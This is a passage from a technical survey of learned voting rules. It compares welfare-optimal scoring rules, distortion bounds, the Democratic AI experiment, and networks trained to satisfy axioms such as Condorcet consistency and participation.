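Subtracting 2/18 from each score and doubling the result gives 1, 1/3 and 0 without changing the winner. In the nine-voter election (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*), *b* overtakes *a* only if a second place earns more than 0.4. Here it earns 1/3, so *a* wins. The expected welfare of *a* is 3.50, compared with 3.33 for Borda's winner *b*.

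Borda's optimality, mentioned earlier, assumes instead that each utility is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of the three places are then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are evenly spaced like Borda's points. Both assumptions could be called "uniform utilities", but they give different winners on the same ballots.

Anil and Bao drew utilities from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives utilities that sum to 1 and has one parameter, α. At α = 1 every set of utilities is equally likely. With smaller values, voters care almost entirely about one candidate, and with larger values they are nearly indifferent. With three candidates, the optimal score for second place rises from 0 (Plurality) when α is tiny towards 0.5 (Borda) when α is large. At α = 2 it is about 0.38, and *a* is still the best winner for the nine voters. At α = 3 it is about 0.405, and *b*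 is the best winner.

### Products and minimums

Anil and Bao write that no theoretical results exist for general social welfare functions. But under the same assumptions, the optimum is easy to find for Nash welfare, the product of the utilities. The expected value of a product of independent numbers is the product of their expected values, so the best candidate is the one with the highest product when each first place contributes a factor of 11/18, each second 5/18 and each third 2/18. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this too is a scoring rule. Its points are equivalent to 1, 0.54 and 0, so a second place is worth even more than under Borda.

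The best rule for Rawlsian welfare, which is the utility of the worst-off voter, depends only on how many voters put each candidate in each place, but it is not a scoring rule. The table gives the candidates' expected welfare with nine voters when all utilities that sum to 1 are equally likely.

| Welfare function | *a* | *b* | *c* | Best winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.50 | 3.33 | 2.17 | *a* |
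| Product (in units of 10⁻⁵) | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.06 | *b* |
| Minimum | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.035 | *b* |

Four voters rank *a* last, but only one ranks *b* last. Low utilities reduce a product or a minimum much more than a sum, so *b* wins on both of those measures.

Even without a formula, a designer can find the best winner by simulation. For each ballot, the computer draws a set of utilities at random and assigns them to the candidates in the order of the ballot. After many repetitions, it elects the candidate with the highest average welfare. This works for any welfare function as long as voters' utilities are independent and their distribution is known. A trained network would be faster, but it could not elect better winners on average. Networks are more useful when voters' utilities are correlated and the designer has only a sample of past elections. Few, if any, of those elections will have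 the same ballots as the next one, so the designer needs a method that generalises from similar cases.

### Networks that copy an oracle

Anil and Bao trained networks to copy an oracle's choices from the rankings alone. The elections had up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, as in their tests with classical rules. They drew utilities from three Dirichlet distributions: uniform (α = 1), polarised (α below 1) and indecisive (α above 1). The table shows how often each rule elected the oracle's choice, first for utilitarian and then for egalitarian welfare.

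| Rule | Uniform | Polarised | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| DeepSets | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.57 |
| Perceptron | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.54 |
| Plurality | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.39, 0.31 |
| Borda | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.53 |
| Copeland | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.48 |
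| Maximin | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.45 |
| Optimal scoring rule | 0.65, – | 0.65, – | 0.67, – |

The networks clearly beat the classical rules for utilitarian welfare, but so does the optimal scoring rule, which uses only one number per place. Borda does poorly partly because its points don't suit these distributions. With 29 candidates, α = 1 and no points for last place, second place should earn about 0.75 times as many points as first, but Borda gives it 0.96 times as many. The experiment therefore shows that networks can find a nearly optimal rule without being told its form, but not that they can improve on a well-chosen scoring rule. The plain perceptron also does about as well as the set networks.

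Most of the networks match the oracle slightly more often than the optimal rule does. Anil and Bao explain that the optimal rule maximises expected welfare, whereas the table measures how often a rule finds the best candidate. The value of a first place is the most uncertain, since with three candidates it can be anything from 1/3 to 1. A candidate with many first and last places therefore has a less predictable total, and among several candidates with similar expected welfare, the least predictable one is more likely to have the highest actual welfare. Training a network to copy the oracle probably makes it favour such candidates. By the theorem of Boutilier and colleagues, no network can beat the optimal rule's expected welfare on these distributions, however often it matches the oracle.

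Anil and Bao also plotted each winner's welfare as a fraction of the best candidate's, and the networks again did better than the classical rules.

The egalitarian results have no known optimum for comparison, and the formula for this welfare function contains a sign problem. As printed, it is

```
sum of utilities  +  λ · ( sum over voters of ( voter's utility − lowest utility ) )
```

The second term rewards inequality when λ is positive, so it is the equality-promoting penalty that Anil and Bao describe only when λ is negative. With λ = −μ and *n* voters, the formula becomes (1 − μ) times the sum plus μ*n* times the minimum, a mixture of utilitarian and Rawlsian welfare. For the nine voters, *a* is the best winner up to a μ of about 0.28, and *b* is better above that. Anil and Bao do not report the weight they used, so it is unclear how egalitarian the learned rules are.

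### Training on welfare directly

Li and colleagues tested whether training on expected welfare (the welfare loss) works better than copying the oracle (the rule loss). They trained their voter–candidate graph network five times with each loss, for utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian welfare, on three kinds of data:

- Dirichlet utilities with α = 1.
- Spatial elections, in which voters and candidates are random points in a unit cube and a voter's utility for a candidate is 1 minus the distance between them.
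- Film ratings from the MovieLens database, with viewers as voters and films as candidates.

The synthetic training elections had 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates, and the validation elections had 75 voters and 15 candidates. For the films, the network trained on 5,000 elections with at most 25 viewers and 7 films, and the validation elections had 30 viewers and 10 films.

When the network sees only rankings, the welfare loss did better than the other loss for all three welfare functions. The size of the gain is less clear, since Li and colleagues show it as training curves. They compare the two losses only with each other. On the Dirichlet data, they could have added the optimal scoring rules for the sum and the product, which would have shown how much welfare each network still loses.

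The spatial data are a more interesting test because a candidate near the centre of the cube is fairly good for everyone. One voter's ballot therefore carries information about other voters' utilities, so the best rule need not be a scoring rule. But the utility formula is a problem for Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities. Opposite corners of a unit cube are 1.73 apart, so utilities can be as low as −0.73, and two negative utilities for the same candidate have a positive product. Li and colleagues do not explain how they handled this, so their Nash results on spatial data are hard to interpret.

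### Judging by the worst case

These results are all averages over utilities the designer assumed. Distortion is instead measured using the worst utilities that fit the ballots. Ebadian and colleagues computed it for small elections in which each voter's utilities sum to 1. The table shows the worst ratio over all profiles. A randomised scoring rule elects each candidate with probability proportional to their points, so randomised Plurality is random dictatorship.

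| Rule | 2 candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-winner scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Randomised Plurality | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

With three candidates, Plurality achieves the ratio of 5.5. In its worst case, each candidate gets a third of the first places, and the winner's supporters are indifferent between all three. The winner is then worth 1/3 to a third of the voters and nothing to the rest, an average of 1/9. A rival can be worth 1 to one third of the voters, 1/2 to another third and 1/3 to the winner's own supporters, an average of 11/18, which is 5.5 times as much. These utilities are the corners of the triangle used earlier, where the worst case always lies, whereas average welfare depends on the triangle's centre.

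For larger numbers of candidates *m*, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* gives a lower bound of ½√*m* on the distortion of any rule, and a randomised rule whose distortion is within a factor of four of that bound. Boutilier and colleagues prove the lower bound by dividing the voters into √*m* equal groups, each with its own favourite candidate. Any lottery must give some group's favourite a probability of at most 1/√*m*. If that group cares only about its favourite and everyone else is indifferent, the lottery loses most of the available welfare.

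Growth rates of distortion can be misleading when there are few candidates. The Golden Rule has the best growth rate of all randomised scoring rules, but with five candidates its distortion is 3.17. The harmonic rule, which awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, has a lower distortion of 2.68.

Metric distortion, another version of the theory, treats voters and candidates as points in a space, as in Li and colleagues' spatial elections, and compares candidates by their average distance from the voters. It does not require utilities to sum to 1. Suppose one voter prefers *a* and one prefers *b*. If the rule elects *a*, the worst case puts the first voter halfway between the candidates and the second exactly at *b*, which makes the average distance to *a* three times that to *b*. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case ratio to 2. Without randomness, 3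 is also the best achievable worst-case ratio for electing a single winner from any number of candidates.

The best ratio for lotteries in this setting has fallen quickly. A 2024 rule achieved 2.753. In 2026 the ratio fell to 2.5, and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) then lowered it to 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.1248 with an analysis whose main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT models. No rule can do better than 2.1126. According to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin, 2026), these were still the best bounds in November.

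The rule that Cai and colleagues use extends the game that defines maximal lotteries, which have a metric distortion of 3. In the extended game, one player draws several candidates from the same lottery, the other picks one challenger, and a random voter chooses a favourite among these candidates. Drawing two candidates lowers the distortion to 7/3. Cai and colleagues lower it further, to 2.1248, by replacing the number of draws with a carefully chosen function.

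### Why lotteries help only in the worst case

In the earlier example of two evenly matched candidates, the loser could have three times the winner's welfare, with 1.5 for every two voters against the winner's 0.5. A coin toss between them has an expected welfare of 1, which lowers the ratio to 1.5 whichever candidate the utilities favour.

This protection is useful because the worst-case utilities depend on the rule's choice. When the designer assumes a fixed distribution, the utilities don't depend on that choice, so the earlier proof that no lottery beats the best single candidate applies.

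For the nine voters, the lottery with the lowest distortion elects *a* with a probability of about 48 per cent, *b* with 38 and *c* with 14. Its worst ratio is 1.69, compared with 3.1 for electing *a*. When all utilities that sum to 1 are equally likely, its expected welfare is 3.25 instead of 3.50, a loss of about 7 per cent. Whether the better worst case justifies this loss depends on how far the designer trusts the assumed distribution.

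Anil and Bao leave the worst-case performance of learned rules to future research and warn against relying on such rules until someone has studied it. Ebadian and colleagues provide some tools for doing so. Their linear program finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for a given profile, in under 150 seconds for simulated elections with 1,000 voters and 60 candidates. A faster algorithm computes the distortion of any lottery on a given profile, including a network's output. A designer could therefore check a network's result before accepting it, though checking one profile does not show how the network behaves on others.

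*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses an intermediate standard. It assumes that voters' rankings are noisy reports of their utilities, and it averages over the noise but takes the worst case over the distribution of utilities. The designer therefore has to know how the noise is distributed, but doesn't need to know the distribution of utilities.

### Can utilities be compared and predicted?

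Adding up utilities assumes that one voter's 0.5 means the same as another's. Boutilier and colleagues concede that standard utility theory gives little basis for this assumption. The theory derives a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. These choices show how the person weighs outcomes against each other, but not how strongly they feel compared with somebody else.

Making every voter's utilities sum to 1 avoids the question by giving all voters equal weight. This is attractive as a principle of fairness, but it ignores how strongly each voter feels, so a voter who barely cares counts as much as one whose job depends on the result. Even small differences in how much voters care can change which winner is best. If the three *bca* voters cared just over one ninth more than everyone else, *b* would overtake *a* as the best winner under the uniform assumption.

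Boutilier and colleagues reply that the assumption holds at least approximately in many economic applications, and that their learning method could also use other welfare functions. Nash welfare, the product of the voters' utilities, partly avoids the objection. Doubling one voter's utilities doubles every candidate's product and leaves the order unchanged, so nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel. But Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to a voter's utilities can change the winner. Rawlsian welfare has both problems because it has to identify the worst-off voter.

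The designer must also know the distribution of utilities, which ballots alone do not reveal. Under every distribution that meets Boutilier and colleagues' conditions, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. Past ballots would therefore look the same whether α was 2 or 3, although the best winner for the nine voters differs. A designer needs ratings or surveys to tell the two apart, and these again raise the question of whether different people's numbers are comparable. Four stars from a generous film reviewer may express less enthusiasm than three from a strict one.

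Real ballots don't meet those conditions, since some rankings are much more common than others. Boutilier and colleagues call the assumption that all rankings are equally likely unrealistic, and their sampling method avoids it. The method works with any distribution and looks for the scoring rule with the highest welfare on a sample of elections with known utilities. Finding that rule is computationally hard in general, but they report that integer programming can find it in practice. In their experiments, both the resulting rules and Borda lost very little welfare on average. This suggests that in many ordinary elections a designer has little to gain from a more complicated rule, at least if voters report their rankings honestly.

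### Who chooses the welfare function?

Even if utilities were known and comparable, someone would have to choose whether to maximise their sum, product or minimum, and in the nine-voter example this choice decides the winner. A company may be entitled to make that choice for a recommender system it designs, but a programmer has no obvious right to make it for a public election.

One way to avoid specifying a welfare function is to let the people affected choose the rule. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a rule to win votes in an investment game. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 per cent. The rule then divides the fund among the players. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins.

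Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played, then trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They trained another network to divide the fund so as to win as many of these simulated votes as possible. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid round. The researchers added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

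With 2,508 participants, the final learned rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal division and 60.8 per cent against giving each player the return on their own contribution. It won 54.5 per cent against the strongest rival, which paid players according to the share of their coins they contributed. When inequality was greatest, its share against that rival was 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from half. Like that rival, the learned rule rewards contributions relative to what a player started with, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

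The rule's popularity depended partly on training it with simulated players that imitated real people. Koster and colleagues trained another rule with simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this second rule paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. In a vote between the two rules, 57.2 per cent of 736 participants preferred the one based on human data. When everyone started with the same amount, there was no reliable difference.

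The experiment shows that a designer can optimise a rule for people's approval instead of a formula, but the designer still has choices to make. Koster and colleagues chose to compare rules by majority vote, gave each player one vote, and picked the rival rules. Majority voting is itself a voting rule, and it ignores how strongly people feel. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the name "Democratic AI", arguing that the method is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The objection has merit because participants voted on finished rules and had no part in setting the agenda. Koster and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept in a simple game.

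*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and related research, including the AI Economist, a network that sets taxes in a simulated economy to maximise the product of total income and a measure of equality. Its designers chose that objective themselves. The simulated workers learned to move income between tax years to avoid tax. Tacchetti and colleagues caution that results from simulated people are only as reliable as the model of those people, which also applies to a voting rule trained on simulated utilities.

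## Fairness axioms in learned rules

Training a rule to maximise welfare requires utilities, which ballots do not contain. Axioms refer only to ballots and winners, so a designer can check them on any profile without assuming anything about how strongly voters feel. The three ways to make a learned rule respect an axiom are to build it into the network, to restrict the network's output, and to add a loss term that penalises violations. The first two guarantee the axiom for every profile, whereas a loss term only makes violations less likely.

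### Guarantees from the network and from its output

Designers usually build in anonymity and neutrality, either through the network's structure or by averaging its outputs over all renamings of the voters or candidates. Averaging over only some of them doesn't guarantee either property. Hornischer and Terzopoulou made their networks exactly neutral by averaging over all 120 renamings of five candidates. But 55 voters can be ordered in about 10⁷³ ways, so to try to make a perceptron both neutral and anonymous, they averaged over 120 random combinations of renamings and reorderings. The perceptron passed their anonymity test on 89.8 per cent of profiles and their neutrality test on 86.8 per cent.

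Li and colleagues point out that a network satisfies the Condorcet axiom if it gives positive probability only to candidates in the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate, who therefore wins with certainty whatever the network's weights. In the nine-voter election (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*), the set is just *a*. With the ballots 4 *abc*, 3 *bca* and 2 *cab*, the majorities form a cycle, so the set contains all three candidates and the network can give any of them positive probability.

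This guarantee can reduce welfare. In case 2 of the earlier utility table, the network must elect *a*, with a welfare of 2.30, when *b* would give 4.30. The guarantee also leaves fewer profiles to learn from, because a profile with a Condorcet winner has a fixed output and contributes no gradient.

The Smith set does not guarantee the Pareto axiom either. Suppose three voters submit *abcd*, *bcda* and *cdab*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, so all four candidates are in the Smith set, even though every voter prefers *c* to *d*. Hornischer and Terzopoulou write that all the rules in their study satisfy Pareto, but one of them, Top Cycle, elects the whole Smith set and so violates Pareto in this example. A designer can also exclude Pareto-dominated candidates from the Smith set, and at least one candidate will always remain.

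These filters suit axioms that can be checked on a single profile. Monotonicity, participation and independence compare the results on two profiles, so whether a winner is acceptable on one profile depends on who wins on the other. For these axioms, designers have mostly used loss terms.

### Axioms as loss terms

The networks of Hornischer and Terzopoulou give each candidate a separate score between 0 and 1, and every candidate who scores above 0.5 wins. Several candidates can therefore win, or none. Their losses are:

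- *Anonymity*: reorder the voters at random several times, and average the difference between the outputs before and after.
- *Condorcet*: if there is a Condorcet winner, measure the difference between the output and a certain win for that candidate.
- *Pareto*: for every pair in which all voters prefer *x* to *y*, add the score of *y*.
- *Independence*: pick pairs of candidates at random, shuffle every ballot while keeping the order of the pair, and add up the changes in the pair's outputs.
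- *No winner*: if the highest score is below 0.5, add the shortfall.

Except for Pareto and the missing winner, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lotteries are equal and grows as they become more different.

A network that ignores the ballots has zero anonymity loss and zero independence loss, so these two terms alone would reward a useless rule. Only the Condorcet and Pareto terms make the network respond to voters' preferences. The independence term is also stricter than the axiom, since it penalises any change in the two candidates' outputs, even if the loser still loses.

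Li and colleagues wrote a loss for monotonicity. Their network receives a number *s*(*i*, *c*) for each voter *i* and candidate *c*, which is higher when the voter ranks the candidate higher. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that *c* wins, the loss is

```
sum over all i and c of  max( 0,  − ∂p(c) / ∂s(i, c) )
```

A term in the loss is positive only when slightly more support from a voter would lower the candidate's chances. Training on this loss requires the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute, so each training step uses a random subset of the candidates.

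Even a loss of zero on every profile would not make the rule monotonic for ranked ballots. When *c* moves up one place on a ballot, another candidate moves down, and the loss covers only the effect of *c*'s move. If the most probable candidate wins, a candidate can also gain probability and still lose. Extra support for *a* might change the lottery over *a*, *b* and *c* from (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) to (0.41, 0.45, 0.14), which satisfies the condition but makes *b* the winner.

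In their experiments, the monotonicity loss fell to zero for networks trained on welfare, even without the extra term. This is expected, because a candidate's welfare never falls when a voter values the candidate more. Instant runoff was a harder test because it is not monotonic. Adding the term reduced the monotonicity loss without lowering the network's accuracy. However, their network matches instant runoff in only about half of elections, so it could become more monotonic without matching instant runoff less often.

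### Accurate copies that are not neutral

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether a network that accurately copies a neutral rule is nearly neutral itself. They used a perceptron, a convolutional network and their anonymous network, which averages over ballots. They trained each on Plurality, Borda and Copeland, using about three million profiles with up to 77 voters and 7 candidates, and tested each axiom on 400 profiles.

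The copies were accurate but often violated neutrality. The anonymous network's copy of Plurality gave the wrong set of winners on 4.6 per cent of profiles and failed the neutrality test on 19.5 per cent. The perceptron and the convolutional network also violated anonymity, though usually less often than neutrality. Results for the other axioms were better. Some copies of Plurality elected the Condorcet winner more often than Plurality does, and copies of Copeland satisfied independence more often than Copeland does.

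Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that these percentages are not directly comparable. A network counts as accurate on a profile if it gives one correct answer, but it counts as neutral only if its answers match across 50 random renamings of the candidates. If mistakes fell independently on each renamed version, a network with 95.4 per cent accuracy would pass the neutrality test on only about half of the profiles, even allowing for small elections with few possible renamings. The network passed on 80.5 per cent, so its mistakes are probably concentrated in particular elections, such as close ones. In the other 19.5 per cent, at least one of the 50 renamings would change who wins, though the rest might not. That would still be unacceptable in a public election, where the order of names on the list should never matter.

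Their second experiment tested Xia's idea of teaching networks the symmetries by training them on copies of the profiles with the candidates renamed or the voters reordered. They adjusted the labels to match. Accuracy held up, but the networks were no more neutral or anonymous than networks trained with the same number of fresh profiles. For two of the three designs, renamed profiles almost always gave worse neutrality than fresh ones.

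The explanation is simple, at least under impartial culture. The designer was as likely to draw the renamed profile as the original, and the target rule, being neutral, would have given it the same label. The extra examples therefore contain nothing that fresh examples lack. The loss also treats the original and renamed profiles as unrelated examples, so it never directly penalises the network for treating them differently.

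Renaming is still useful when data are scarce. The perceptron and the anonymous network each reached almost the same accuracy when trained on 10 per cent fresh profiles and 90 per cent renamed ones as when trained on fresh profiles alone. A designer with a few thousand real elections could therefore use renaming to build a much larger training set.

### Rules trained only on axioms

In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou dropped the target rule and trained networks on the axiom losses alone, with up to 55 voters and 5 candidates. The anonymous network did best and needed only the Condorcet, Pareto and no-winner loss terms. They made it neutral afterwards by averaging over all renamings of the candidates. The table shows the percentage of applicable profiles, sampled under impartial culture, on which each rule satisfied each axiom. Every rule listed scored 100 for anonymity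 and Pareto, which are included in the averages.

| Rule | Average of five axioms | Condorcet | Independence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 88.6 | 100 | 43.0 | 100 |
| Kemeny | 87.9 | 100 | 39.2 | 100 |
| Network after averaging | 87.6 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 100 |
| Borda | 86.5 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 100 |
| Copeland | 85.6 | 100 | 28.0 | 100 |
| Plurality | 81.8 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 100 |
| Network before averaging | 81.7 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 72.5 |

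Stable Voting, which Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit proposed in 2023, is the best known rule in this comparison. It first discards the narrowest victory in every majority cycle. If several candidates are then undefeated, it considers those who would win if some rival dropped out, and elects the one with the largest majority over that rival.

The network's average is within a point of Stable Voting's, and which of the two scores higher is uncertain. With 400 test profiles, chance alone moves the independence score by two or three points. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the test five times, the network averaged 88.5 and Stable Voting 88.1. The network also scored higher when voters and candidates were represented as points on a plane, but lower on two other kinds of simulated preferences.

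No rule can score 100 on every axiom, because Arrow's theorem rules out combining anonymity, Pareto and independence. The network showed one of the trade-offs after additional training rounds of 20,000 steps, when its Condorcet score rose from 97.5 to 100 but its independence score fell from 46 to 35. A final round added the independence loss, but the independence score still fell, to 32.

The separate columns deserve more attention than the average, which gives each axiom the same weight. The independence score also depends heavily on the number of altered profiles tested. A dictatorship would score 100 for neutrality, Pareto and independence. The perfect Pareto scores are also doubtful. Anti-Plurality, which elects the candidates with the fewest last places, scored 100 too, but it elects both *a* and *b* when every voter submits *abc*, although they all prefer *a* to *b*. Either the test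 missed violations or it included few profiles of this kind.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou call the learned rule substantially different from existing ones because its set of winners differs from that of every rule they compared it with on at least 9 per cent of profiles. Most of this difference concerns ties. Their figures imply that the network and Stable Voting elect different sets on 9.5 per cent of profiles, but that one set contains the other on all but 2.4 per cent of profiles. In one of their examples where neither set contains the other, with eight voters and five candidates, the network elects *a* while Stable Voting, Borda and Copeland elect *b*. The network scores *a* at 0.51 and *b* at 0.49, and the two tie head to head.

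The experiment shows that a network can match the best known rules without training on examples of them. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest that those rules may therefore already be close to the best possible. For a designer choosing a rule today, Stable Voting and Kemeny have an advantage over a learned rule because they are proven to satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Condorcet principle, and anyone can recount the votes.

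### Training for participation

Applying participation to a rule that outputs lotteries requires defining when a voter prefers one lottery to another. *DeepVoting* uses stochastic dominance. For a voter with the ranking *abc*, one lottery dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to *a*, and at least as much to *a* and *b* together. The dominating lottery then gives the voter at least as much expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the ranking. A rule satisfies participation in this sense if, for every voter on every profile, the lottery that results when the voter votes dominates the one that results when the voter abstains.

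To turn this into a loss, let *V*(*i*, *k*) be the probability that one of voter *i*'s top *k* candidates wins if everybody votes, and let *H*(*i*, *k*) be the same probability if voter *i* stays at home. The loss that matches the definition is

```
max over all i and k of  ( H(i, k) − V(i, k) )
```

Suppose voting gives an *abc* voter the lottery (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), while staying at home gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). For *k* = 1 the difference is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which favours voting. For *k* = 2 it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the loss is at least 0.2. A voter who likes *b* nearly as much as *a* would do better by staying at home.

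The formula printed in *DeepVoting* subtracts the other way round, so it penalises rules under which voting helps. This may be only a misprint, but some results suggest that the experiments used the reversed formula. Plurality and Borda satisfy participation exactly, even with lotteries for ties, so near-perfect copies should have a loss close to zero. But before training for participation, the best copy of Plurality had a loss of 0.247 and the best copy of Borda 0.296. The reversed formula would give sizeable losses like these, because it counts every close election in which one ballot helps its voter. The evidence is mixed, since another copy of Borda that clearly responded to the ballots had a loss of zero, which the reversed formula does not explain.

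The designers took the networks they had trained to copy known rules and trained them for 40 more passes over 1,056 profiles with 11 candidates and 44 voters, this time adding the participation loss to the rule loss. For each profile, they had to compute the network's output for the full electorate and for every electorate with one voter missing, so each run took about 12 hours. The table gives the losses on new profiles for networks that received all three embeddings.

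| Target rule | Participation loss before | Participation loss after | Rule loss before | Rule loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 0.2220 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0051 |
| Plurality | 0.0713 | 0.0000 | 0.0005 | 0.0294 |
| Maximin | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0330 | 0.0323 |
| Borda | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0381 | 0.0432 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1629 | 0.1629 |

The instant runoff network has zero participation loss because its output hardly depends on the ballots, as its rule loss of about 0.16 suggests. A voter who stays home doesn't change the output, so the loss is zero in either direction, as it would be for any rule with a constant output.

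Several other networks reached zero in the same way. For the copy of Borda that received only the weighted tournament, the rule loss rose from 0.009 to 0.162 during the extra training, so it probably stopped responding to the ballots. This also suggests that the loss was reversed, since a good copy of Borda already satisfies the intended condition and should have needed little change.

After the extra training, the network still copied Copeland closely, and its participation loss was zero to four decimal places. Achieving both required all three embeddings. With the plain tournament alone, the participation loss fell only from 0.261 to 0.144, and with rank frequencies alone it reached zero only because the network stopped copying Copeland. Copeland always elects the Condorcet winner, so copying it closely with zero participation loss appears to conflict with a theorem.

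### The clash between participation and the Condorcet axiom

Moulin's proof that no single-winner rule can satisfy both axioms used four candidates and 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered the number of voters to 12 and proved that this is the minimum. They wrote the two axioms as a long logical formula, with one true-or-false variable for each election and possible winner, and had a computer search for a rule that makes the formula true. For 15 voters, the formula had 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses.

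With four candidates, the search found a rule that satisfies both axioms for up to 11 voters, but no such rule exists for 12 or more. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of head-to-head margins, and it elects a Maximin winner in 99.8 per cent of them. This is automated mechanism design in its original form. Unlike a trained network, the table comes with a proof that it satisfies both axioms on every profile with four candidates and up to 11 voters.

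Brandt and colleagues also prove that Maximin already violates participation with four candidates and seven voters, however it breaks ties. A small example in the style of their proof shows why. Six voters submit

```
abdc   dcab   bdca   bdca   cabd   cabd
```

Candidates *b* and *c* tie because each gets two votes in their worst head-to-head comparison. Suppose the tie-break elects *b*. If a seventh voter then submits *abcd*, *c* gets at least three votes in every comparison and wins alone, though this voter prefers *b*. If the tie-break instead elects *c*, a seventh voter who submits *dcba* makes *b* the only winner, though this voter prefers *c*. Breaking the tie by lottery doesn't help, since either voter would prefer the lottery to the result of voting. Maximin satisfies participation only for up to three candidates, although *DeepVoting* lists it among the rules known to satisfy the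 axiom.

The Condorcet axiom and participation still clash under lotteries if participation has the strong meaning used in *DeepVoting*, that voting always leads to a dominating lottery. Brandt and colleagues proved that the clash again arises once there are 12 voters. Strong participation implies that a voter who joins can never make either their best or their worst possible winner worse. They had already shown that no rule that returns sets of winners can meet both of these conditions and the Condorcet axiom once there are 12 voters.

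The Copeland network accepts electorates of any size and has 11 candidates, so it must violate one of the two axioms on some profiles. It may fail to elect some Condorcet winners, since its rule loss is not quite zero, or it may violate participation on profiles outside the test. The test compared only electorates of 44 and 43 voters, while the proof adds and removes voters several times. Violations are also rare, occurring in about 4 per cent of profiles according to an estimate that *DeepVoting* cites. The network may well violate participation less often than Copeland does, which would be an improvement, but the theorem rules out satisfying both axioms on every profile. The theorem also applies to any network whose output the designer restricts to the Smith set.

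### Weaker forms of participation

The strong condition is demanding because stochastic dominance leaves many lotteries unranked. Suppose a voter who ranks *a* above *b* above *c* gets *b* for certain by voting, and a coin toss between *a* and *c* by staying at home. Neither lottery dominates the other, so the strong condition fails, although the voter may well prefer to vote. A weaker condition forbids only cases where the lottery from staying at home dominates the lottery from voting.

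Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) proved in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that maximal lotteries satisfy both this weaker condition and the Condorcet axiom. They compare two lotteries *p* and *q* by drawing a candidate from each. A voter's margin for *p* over *q* is the probability that the voter prefers the candidate from *p*, minus the probability that the voter prefers the one from *q*. *M*(*N*, *p*, *q*) is the sum of these margins over all voters in an electorate *N*. A lottery *p* is maximal for *N* if *M*(*N*, *p*, *q*) is at least zero for every lottery *q*.

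Now suppose that a group *S* considers staying at home. Let *p* be the maximal lottery if everybody votes, and *p*′ the maximal lottery without the group. The margins of the group are those of the whole electorate minus those of the remaining voters *R*:

```
M(S, p, p′)  =  M(N, p, p′) − M(R, p, p′)
             =  M(N, p, p′) + M(R, p′, p)   ≥  0
```

The second line holds because swapping two lotteries reverses the sign. Both of its terms are at least zero, since *p* is maximal for *N* and *p*′ is maximal for *R*. The group therefore does not, on balance, prefer the result of staying at home, so its members cannot all be clearly better off under that result.

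The table covers rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, in elections with four or more candidates. It shows how their conflict with participation depends on the version of participation.

| Version of participation | Compatible with the Condorcet axiom? |
|---|---|
| Single winner: voting never leads to a worse winner | no, from 12 voters |
| Lotteries: voting always gives a dominating lottery | no, from 12 voters |
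| Lotteries: a group's total margin never favours staying at home | yes, with maximal lotteries |
| Lotteries: staying at home is never clearly better for every member of a group | yes, with several rules |

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies the version based on total margins, provided that duplicating the whole electorate leaves the result unchanged. A network trained on these requirements would therefore have a single correct target, which a linear program already computes. The weakest version allows more rules, but some of them are poor. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every candidate the same chance, even a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

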